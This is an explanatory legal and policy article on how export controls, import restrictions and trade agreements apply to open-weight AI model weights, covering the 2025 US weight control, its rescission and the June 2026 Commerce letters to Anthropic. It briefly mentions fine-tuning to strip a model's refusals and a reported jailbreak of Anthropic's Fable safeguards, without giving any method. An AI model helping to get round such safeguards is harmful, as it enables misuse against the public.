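# Open-weight AI models in export controls, trade rules and digital trade agreements

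## What an open-weight model is, and which trade rules can reach it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Developers in China, the United States and Europe publish such models in online repositories, and people in other countries run them, alter them and sell services built on them. Export controls, domestic restrictions on foreign technology, and trade agreements can all affect these activities. Governments wrote most of this law for goods, conventional software and ordinary services, and they are still working out how it applies to weights, which cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. The United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its export-control list in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026. China has drafted a fast-track licence for open-source releases.

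### Weights, and what "open" leaves out

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Because training is the expensive part and the weights hold its result, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats them as the component that matters most for governance. Anyone with the weights, fairly standard code and enough chips can run the model. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on new data), including to remove the refusals its developer built in.

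Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on one ordinary hard drive, although running the model takes powerful hardware.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file and sells access to the model as a service, so it can watch for abuse, fix flaws for everyone at once, or cut a customer off. Publishing the weights gives all of this up for good. A developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count among the defining features of open-weight risk. (The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote that framework, so the point doesn't come only from opponents of openness.)

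Most open-weight models aren't open source, though people often call them that. In software, the term means that anyone may use, inspect, change and redistribute a program, and that the source code comes with it in the form a programmer would want for changing it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* grew out of the discovery that nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system. The weights are enough to adapt a model, but rebuilding it or checking what went into it requires the training data and training code, and developers usually withhold some or all of these.

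The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, proposed four labels for these differences:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with weights, deployment code, training code and all the training data.
- "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data where sharing is legally or technically impossible, so long as the developer describes what is missing.
- "Open Weights AI" comes with weights and deployment code under a licence that doesn't restrict use.
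- "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files under a licence that does restrict use, for example by purpose or by country.

The analyst firm RedMonk applied these labels to 40 leading downloadable models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. It classed half as open weights, half as weights available, and none as open source. RedMonk left out models whose developers publish everything, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, because it considered them not particularly competitive.

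Kimi K3 belongs in the most restricted of the four groups. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, but a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Purely internal use stays free. Such terms are hard to enforce once the model has been released. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite a licence that expressly prohibited it. The terms still matter for trade law, because a contract gives a regulator a basis for action that a download alone doesn't.

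### Four routes abroad

Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* recounts that Kimi K3 first went abroad as a hosted service, which Moonshot offered from 16 July 2026 only through its own platform. A customer in Germany who used it sent a prompt to computers Moonshot controlled and got text back, so the prompt and the answer crossed the border but the weights did not. The leading American models reach foreign users in the same way, which *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) describes as access to a capability without possession of the technology. But an article in Just Security notes that a user in a restricted country could try to get a hosted model to write code for a missile guidance system, in which case the answer might itself be controlled technical information.

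Eleven days later, Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository. People could then download the whole model across the border, in any number of copies. Moonshot uploaded the file once. It takes no part in the later downloads, which run between the repository and the user, and has no list of who took a copy.

Moonshot could instead have sent the same 1.56 terabytes to a single foreign customer, over a private link or on a box of drives. This private delivery would move the same data across the border as a public download, but with one sender, one recipient, one destination and probably a contract with a confidentiality clause. Developers of closed models need this kind of transfer to place their weights in a data centre overseas. The American control of 2025 was aimed at such transfers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the control exempted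 publicly available models.

The last route is a copy on a foreign cloud. A cloud company installs the weights on its own machines and sells access to the model. By Willison's count, seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's prices. The American chip company NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service, and the American data company Databricks sells Moonshot's Kimi models as part of its own product. The weights cross the border once, when the provider downloads its copy. After that, an American customer of an American cloud imports nothing, even though the model is Chinese. A customer in Brazil who uses the same cloud imports a service from the United States.

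### Three bodies of rules

Export controls bind the person who sends something out of a country, and often whoever passes it on afterwards. They forbid the transfer unless the government has licensed it or an exception applies. An item can fall under them in two ways. It can be on a control list, which describes items by their technical properties. The American list covers commodities, software and technology, as eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* sets out. End-use and end-user rules instead apply because of an item's purpose or recipient, so they can cover an unlisted item, such as one going to a missile programme or to a company on a government blacklist.

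In export control law, "export" covers more than shipping physical goods. American law is the most explicit about this. *§ 734.13 Export*, from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the US regulations, includes any transmission out of the country. Sending the item on from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and the original country's controls can still apply. A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the company needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would need one.

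Export controls fit private delivery well because there is an exporter to hold responsible and a recipient to vet. They also fit a closed developer's copy on a foreign cloud, and moving that file to a third country later would be a re-export. A public download is harder to fit because it is an export to everywhere at once, with no particular recipient. Whether a hosted service is an export at all is in dispute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Remote access of this kind had historically stayed outside controls on dual-use items (civilian items with military uses), according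 to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access is an export. The legal basis for controlling a hosted model is therefore weaker than for controlling a private shipment of weights, although the hosted model is much easier to stop in practice.

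Import-side restrictions forbid people and companies in the receiving country, or only its public agencies, to buy, use or deal in certain foreign technology. The US Commerce Department, for example, has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies tied to "foreign adversaries" on national security grounds. Sanctions go further and bar Americans from doing any business with a named company. Both depend on some dealing between two parties, and a free download may not count as one. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information, according to Interconnected. A cloud company that has signed Moonshot's reseller agreement can't easily make that argument. Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 has therefore made the model easier for the US government to regulate, at least where big clouds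 serve it. The position of a university researcher who runs a downloaded copy is much the same as before.

Trade agreements bind only governments. Moonshot can't break one, and it can't sue under World Trade Organization (WTO) law; it would have to persuade China to bring a case. The agreements forbid certain kinds of government measure, including measures of the two kinds just described. WTO rules on goods limit tariffs, discrimination between countries and outright bans on imports or exports. The WTO's services treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), forbids members to favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's, or to favour their own suppliers in sectors where they have promised not to. Many newer trade agreements add a digital trade chapter, which typically bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and discrimination against foreign digital products,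 and may contain a source-code clause. Nearly all these agreements let a government depart from its commitments in order to protect its essential security interests.

Which trade rules apply depends largely on whether a model is a good, a service or something else. Paid access to K3 on Moonshot's servers looks like a service, while a box of drives holding the model's weights is a good. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify a file sent over a network, and if the file is free, it isn't clear that any trade has taken place.

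### Published information, and why weights fit badly

Export controls have usually not covered published material. The American regulations exclude most technology and software already available to the public, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their control lists, makes a similar exception for material in the public domain. One reason is that licensing works by vetting recipients, and anyone, including an adversary, can get published material. The other is free expression. The Harvard Law Review essay interprets the American exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

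Litigation over encryption pushed American law in that direction. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The full court withdrew that opinion for rehearing and the government then settled, so the ruling has no legal force, but another appeals court took a similar view of source code in 2000. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to model weights, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read billions of numbers and say what they mean, and because the main use of weights is to make a machine do something. The digital-rights group EFF,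 which represented Bernstein, counters that restrictions on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old restrictions on encryption.

Rozenshtein seems right about what weights are like. The closest analogy in ordinary software is object code, the compiled form that computers run and people don't read. The analogy isn't perfect, since researchers do study weights with computational tools to find out how models work, which Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of publishing weights. But Rozenshtein's argument concerns only what the American constitution would allow a government to restrict. A government that was legally free to control published files could still decide that doing so is pointless.

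The classification also determines whether showing weights to a lab's foreign staff counts as an export. Under American law, showing source code or "technology" to a foreign colleague is a deemed export, but showing object code is not. The United States treated weights as technology in its 2025 entry, which brought labs' foreign staff within the rule.

There is some precedent for controlling public files that people run rather than read. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes a printed book of encryption source code but covers the same code in electronic form. It also covers files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun, even after someone has posted them online. Model weights are more like the gun files than the book. As of August 2026, though, the regulations had no similar exception to keep published weights under control, and such an exception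 would have to apply before the upload to be effective. Once a model like K3 is on a public repository, a licence requirement can still apply to anyone who passes on another copy, but it can't bring back the copies already abroad.

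## The United States' 2025 control on model weights and its exemption for published ones

The exclusion for published material in American export law is older than open-weight models and doesn't mention them. When BIS wrote the first American control on model weights, in January 2025, it used the exclusion's definition of "published" to define which models were exempt. The control's scope therefore depended on wording that suits journal articles, conference talks and ordinary software better than it suits weights.

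### What counts as published

Unclassified technology or software is published, and so outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists examples such as subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and posting on publicly accessible internet sites. Unpublished material can also count if an author sends it to reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, and intends it to become public if accepted. A lab might argue that this last provision covers a pre-release copy of its weights, though BIS seems to have had papers in mind.

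A plain upload to Hugging Face clearly counts as published. Gated downloads are harder to classify because the regulation doesn't mention them and gates differ. Some repositories give access to anyone who enters a name and clicks "I agree". These weights probably count as published too, because the regulation's list includes subscriptions, which may charge money but must be open to any individual who wants one. Other developers review applications and reject some based on the applicant's country or purpose. It's hard to see how those weights are available to the public, since the developer chooses who gets them.

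University export-control offices sometimes take a stricter view. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a publicly accessible website "with no access controls". Read literally, this would disqualify even the click-through form. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists "unrestricted public websites". Neither page is law, and the Washington wording goes further than the regulation. A developer who wants to be sure of the exclusion would still be safer dropping the form.

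The regulation refers to restrictions on further dissemination but does not mention restrictions on use. A licence that forbids weapons work but lets anyone pass on a copy therefore seems to qualify, while one that forbids passing on copies, or sending them to certain countries, seems not to. Weights that an American developer released under the licence of Kimi K3 would probably qualify, because that licence lets anybody copy the model, although large companies need a separate agreement before they sell access to it. Some licences are harder to classify, such as one that requires anyone who passes on a copy to bind the recipient to the same use restrictions. This is in a sense a condition on dissemination, but ordinary open-source licences also impose conditions on redistribution.

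RedMonk classified half of the 40 leading downloadable models as having licences that restrict use. If such restrictions disqualified a model from the exclusion, those models would count as unpublished.

### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule dealt with chips. The part on weights added a new entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN is an Export Control Classification Number; the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.)

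BIS singled out the weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, whereas training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. It also cited how easily people can copy weights and strip out a developer's safeguards.

To decide which models were advanced enough for the entry to cover, BIS used the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for capability, and said it would consider better measures if any emerged. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that China's draft export catalogue also uses. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

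Later training counted towards the compute total, so a developer couldn't avoid the control by stopping just below the threshold and then fine-tuning the model. Collecting and preparing the data didn't count. BIS didn't control models below the threshold because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The government's technical experts expected the generation of models above the threshold to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

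Above the line, the starting point was a licence for every destination in the world, allies included. A developer also needed one to hand the weights from one party to another inside a foreign country. BIS then took much of this back with a licence exception for 19 favoured destinations: the United States itself and 18 partners such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, set a presumption of denial for end users headquartered anywhere else. (One passage of the BIS preamble says that every application would face that presumption, but the regulation itself is narrower.)

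The control treated foreign data centres differently depending on who owned them. For example, the exception let an American developer run its closed model in a São Paulo data centre without a licence if an American or Japanese company owned the site and it met a list of security conditions. If a Brazilian company owned the site, the developer needed a licence and could expect a refusal.

The security conditions required the weights to be stored on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to limit the rate of data flow through every interface with access to the weights, so that nobody could slowly copy them out. The facility's core rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

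The rule left work by a lab's own foreign staff and hosted access to models largely unrestricted. It waived the deemed-export licence for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the favoured destinations, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian lab could have kept working as before. It also put no new limits on hosted access, because BIS wanted foreigners to keep using the best American models through apps and programming interfaces while the model weights stayed in safe places. Commerce took nearly the opposite approach in its June 2026 letters to Anthropic.

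### Weights trained abroad

The control reached foreign developers through the chips they used. It relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to items made abroad with American technology. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology was already subject to the EAR. BIS now treated the data centre as a "plant" and the chips as a "major component" of it, so any weights over the threshold produced there were also subject to the EAR, whatever their destination.

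Under the rule, a Saudi developer that trained a closed model at home on NVIDIA chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a partner in Egypt or to another Saudi company. Compressing the model or training it further on uncontrolled hardware wouldn't have removed this requirement. BIS thought that nobody could train past 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips that depended on American technology. The rule in effect claimed American authority over most of the world's largest closed models.

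BIS also expected American cloud companies to ask some customers whether they meant to export the models they trained. This applied to customers headquartered outside the favoured destinations who rented computing power to train a model over the threshold. If a customer did plan to export the model, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A company that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

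None of this touched a developer, American or foreign, that published its weights.

### Published models, private fine-tunes and the moving floor

A note to ECCN 4E091 exempted any "published" model, as defined in section 734.7. The exemption therefore inherited that definition's uncertainty about whether access gates and licence terms prevent a model from counting as published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), used the looser phrase "widely available model weights", but a model that many people hold under restrictive terms may be widely available without being legally "published".

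The note mainly affected derivatives of open models, because the general exclusion already covered the published weights themselves. If a company downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished. All training counted towards the threshold, so without the note even a lightly fine-tuned version of an open model above 10^26 operations would have needed a licence.

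The note therefore allowed some private training on top of published weights. According to the preamble in the Federal Register, the additional training could use up to 2×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A summary by the American law firm Perkins Coie gives the same percentage but a limit of 2.5×10^25 operations.

The disagreement matters very little. The percentage seems to refer to the operations used to train the open model. If so, 25 percent of that number is at least 2.5×10^25 for any open model above the threshold, and the percentage determines the outcome whichever figure is right. The two versions could give different answers only for open models trained with between 7.5×10^25 and 10^26 operations.

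A second note exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one that matched the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect, this set a minimum amount of training compute for the control to apply, and that minimum rose whenever someone published a better model.

Suppose a company holds a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations. That is twice the threshold, so the company needs a licence or an exception to send the weights abroad. Another developer then publishes an open model trained with 3×10^26 operations. Suppose also that matching its benchmark results takes the same number of operations. The threshold rises to 3×10^26, and the closed model is no longer controlled, although it hasn't changed. The table applies the same assumptions to several closed models.

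| Closed model | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 0.8×10^26 operations | Free (below the threshold) | Free |
| Trained from scratch with 2×10^26 | Under control | Free (below the new floor) |
| Trained from scratch with 4×10^26 | Under control | Under control |
| The new open model plus 0.6×10^26 of private training | Doesn't exist yet | Free (20 percent extra) |
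| The new open model plus 0.9×10^26 of private training | Doesn't exist yet | Under control (30 percent extra) |

The example simplifies the rule. The floor depended on the number of operations needed to match the open model, which may differ from the number its developer used. If the developer was wasteful, and a competent rival could get the same benchmark scores with 1.5×10^26 operations, the floor would be 1.5×10^26 and the closed model in the example would stay under control. The needed number also falls as training methods improve. An old closed model trained with a great deal of computation could then come back under control despite being weaker than a model anyone could download, which can't have been the intention. BIS's explanation refers to closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compared numbers of training operations.

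A developer could work out for itself whether its model was below the floor, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. The best published model didn't have to be American, so a release in China or France could have lifted the control on a closed model in the United States.

### Why BIS exempted open weights, and the charge that this defeated the rule

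In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption did not free any model it knew of from the control. It assessed the best open models as less capable than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computation and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. It also judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". In its view, small research groups could use open models to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. Small companies could build products that the big developers lacked the expertise for. BIS gave the example of translation tools, many of the best of which came from small firms using open-weight models.

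In support, BIS cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report published on 30 July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. The report favored monitoring. As BIS summarized it, the government would keep watching for risks from open-weight models and assess how to respond if heightened risks emerged. The exemption followed the same policy, and BIS worded it so that a later rule could withdraw it.

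The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because a hostile government that can download the best open model for free has no reason to steal a weaker closed one.

American companies were divided over the rule as a whole. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), several prominent AI and technology firms complained that it held back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Much of that argument was about chips. Critics of the open-weight exemption, by contrast, thought the rule controlled too little.

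*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the exemption as a deliberate choice that BIS made knowing the security implications. It objects to what it calls a ratchet effect, in which every improvement in open models releases more closed ones from control. The essay misstates the fine-tuning allowance as 10 percent, but it is right about the ratchet, which follows from the second note. BIS would have answered that it intended this effect, because controlling a model when anyone can download an equally capable one burdens only the people who comply.

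A harder problem for BIS is that the exemption had no upper limit. In the preamble, BIS warns that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could have its full capabilities permanently, and that after one diversion it would be difficult to stop copies from spreading. Publishing the weights creates both problems at once. Yet under the rule, a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian company could have lawfully made them available to everyone, including people in Brazil and China, by publishing them online.

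BIS could accept this only because the best open models were well behind the best closed ones, and that gap has since narrowed. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that evaluators at NIST, the American standards institute, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they rated another, GLM-5.2, as comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the rule had been in force in 2026, Chinese releases might have repeatedly lifted the control on American closed models within a year of those models' completion.

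Still, the charge describes the rule better than it supports dropping the exemption. Without the exemption, the control would have bound American developers who wanted to publish their models. It would also have given the US government a legal claim over Chinese models trained on chips that depend on American technology, but no practical way to stop a Chinese company from uploading one. The same Chinese models would probably have been available to download, with fewer American ones. BIS would also have had to write an exception into section 734.7, as it did for gun files, and somebody would probably have sued, judging by the encryption cases of the 1990s.

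### Non-enforcement and rescission

Nobody had to comply with the control, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register later.

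The department said in its guidance that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and loaded companies with new paperwork, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration also thought the rule harmed relations with other countries. These general complaints are about the scale of the framework and don't show that the new administration had decided closed weights should move freely.

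BIS took eighteen months to issue the formal notice. Until then it had promised not to enforce the rule but had not repealed it, so a cautious lawyer would have told a developer that 4E091 was still in the regulations and that BIS could withdraw its promise.

In mid-November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, mainly about foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips, that also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the release to 15 November, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 16 November and lists the 19th as the scheduled date for publication and legal effect.

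The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's text, which describes the old rule as having "never been enforced". Without an enforcement record, both sides can only predict whether the weight control would have kept any model from those it was meant to exclude, and how much business it would have cost.

### The law on a release of weights now

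As of early December 2026, no general rule requires an American developer to get an export licence to publish a model's weights, however much computation went into the training. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Separately, section 734.7 excludes weights from the EAR once they are on a public site with no restrictions on passing them on, since its exceptions for encryption software and gun files don't mention weights.

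The second protection matters more than the first. If BIS restored 4E091 in its old form, published weights would still be uncontrolled. To control them, BIS would have to amend the definition of "published" or write a rule that overrode it.

Weights that a developer keeps private, or shares only with people it has approved, remain subject to the EAR. Now that 4E091 is gone, though, they will usually not be on any control list, and unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence. As with nearly all American items, the exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to parties on the Entity List (the government's list of foreign organisations that can't receive American items without a licence), and for forbidden end uses such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. The same rules apply to a private fine-tune of an open model, however much extra training it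 involved.

The rescission eased controls most for weights trained abroad. It removed the special rule that applied American law to them because of the chips used to train them, so the Saudi developer in the earlier example no longer needs the US government's permission under that rule to send its model to Egypt. American law can still apply for other reasons, for instance if the developer keeps a copy on a server in Virginia and exports it from there.

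The EAR's exclusion for published material applies only if the material is unclassified. It does not exempt items that only the State Department controls, which fall under that department's arms regulations. A model built to design missiles could fall under those regulations, so its developer would need to check them before uploading it.

BIS can also control weights without any list, by writing to a single company and requiring a licence from it. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and the letters did not appear in the Federal Register. A new model's weights are unpublished, and therefore subject to the EAR, until they are uploaded. A letter that arrived the day before a release would therefore apply to weights that the general rules would not control a day later.

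## The June 2026 letters to Anthropic, and whether Washington could stop a release of weights

The Commerce Department's orders to Anthropic in June 2026 were is-informed letters, a tool it had never before used on an AI model. In such a letter, BIS tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company as soon as it gets the letter, with no public rule or comment period, and BIS keeps the letters confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to cover sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. In April 2025 BIS used one to halt NVIDIA's sales of its H20 chip to China, and NVIDIA took a $5.5 billion charge. National Law Review points out that NVIDIA's own filing to investors is the only public record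 of that letter.

### From the first letter to the return of Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for selected organisations. Fable is the public version, with safeguards against use for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

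In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick gave no reason for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which someone asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already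 known and that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of "the dissemination of the model", but he did not describe its findings.

Commerce backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to certain "trusted partners" without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these include more than 100 American institutions. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the licence requirement, but it didn't mention Fable. According to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos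 model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and he kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a post on X, which Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable became available again the next day. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, according to National Law Review, but by then the limit was no longer due to a licence requirement.

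### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. The section lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned this use of section 4817 on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler told the House committee a month later that BIS doesn't necessarily put is-informed letters through the interagency process it uses for licences. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how a letter could also draw on section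 4817, which has its own procedure.

The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It allows BIS to require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in a note on Mondaq (2026), accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the provision concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, which the firm calls unprecedented. Even civilian users of Fable in countries such as Canada needed a licence.

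The letter also didn't specify what kind of controlled item the models were. Under the EAR, "technology" is information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a missile or a hacking tool, and Lutnick didn't name that other item. The 2025 control had avoided this problem by listing weights, but the new letter covered "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean the weights, the running service or both.

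### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Users of Fable received its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether Anthropic exported anything by giving them this access, and concludes that the government's case is novel and uncertain.

For a foreigner inside the United States, the answer depends on what counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A person chatting with Fable doesn't see its weights, architecture or code. For users abroad, three BIS advisory opinions count against the government. In these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source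 code is transferred. According to the Mondaq note, they were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that authority.

Commerce could reply that a hosted model's abilities can be extracted through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this to its models. If enough answers add up to the model's abilities, then access might amount to a slow release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, which engineers can laboriously turn back into something like source code. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code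 from the deemed-export rule, so the mere possibility of extraction hasn't counted as a release before.

Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that the model's outputs are the export. If Fable wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that code might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This is more plausible than treating all access as an export, but it supports a narrower order. Most chatbot requests don't involve controlled items, so a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous uses, and that was in dispute.

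Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, put these questions to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions statute protects from control. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide either point, and the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

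### Could BIS stop a first publication?

The doubts about hosted access don't carry over to weights. Anyone who downloads a model has the technology itself, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The Harvard Law Review essay, in a footnote, likewise treats access to weights as probably a release. (The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the order through the exclusion for published material. This seems wrong, since many people used Fable but Anthropic had never let the public have the weights.)

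If an American lab received a letter worded like the one of 12 June just before posting the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities on Hugging Face, BIS would have a good argument that the letter was valid. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, and section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS wouldn't need a control-list entry for weights. The finding of risk would also be easier to defend than it was for Fable. A foreign intelligence service that wants to misuse a hosted model has to get past the developer's filters and monitoring, but it can download public weights and remove the safeguards.

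The lab's reply is that making the file public on Monday publishes it, and published material is outside the EAR. Every foreign download happens after that. The earlier transfer, from the lab to Hugging Face, can be a delivery between two American companies inside the United States, which isn't an export. ("Transfer (in-country)" in the letter means a transfer within a foreign country.) On this reading, no controlled item crosses the border.

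BIS long explained its own rules in a similar way. The EAR used to include questions and answers, one of which concerned a scientist who wanted to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. BIS answered that the scientist needed no licence, because the regulations didn't cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. BIS has since removed the questions and answers, but the current definition of "published" still includes manuscripts that an author submits for publication. The 2025 rule also supports the lab's position, since it let developers escape the control by publishing.

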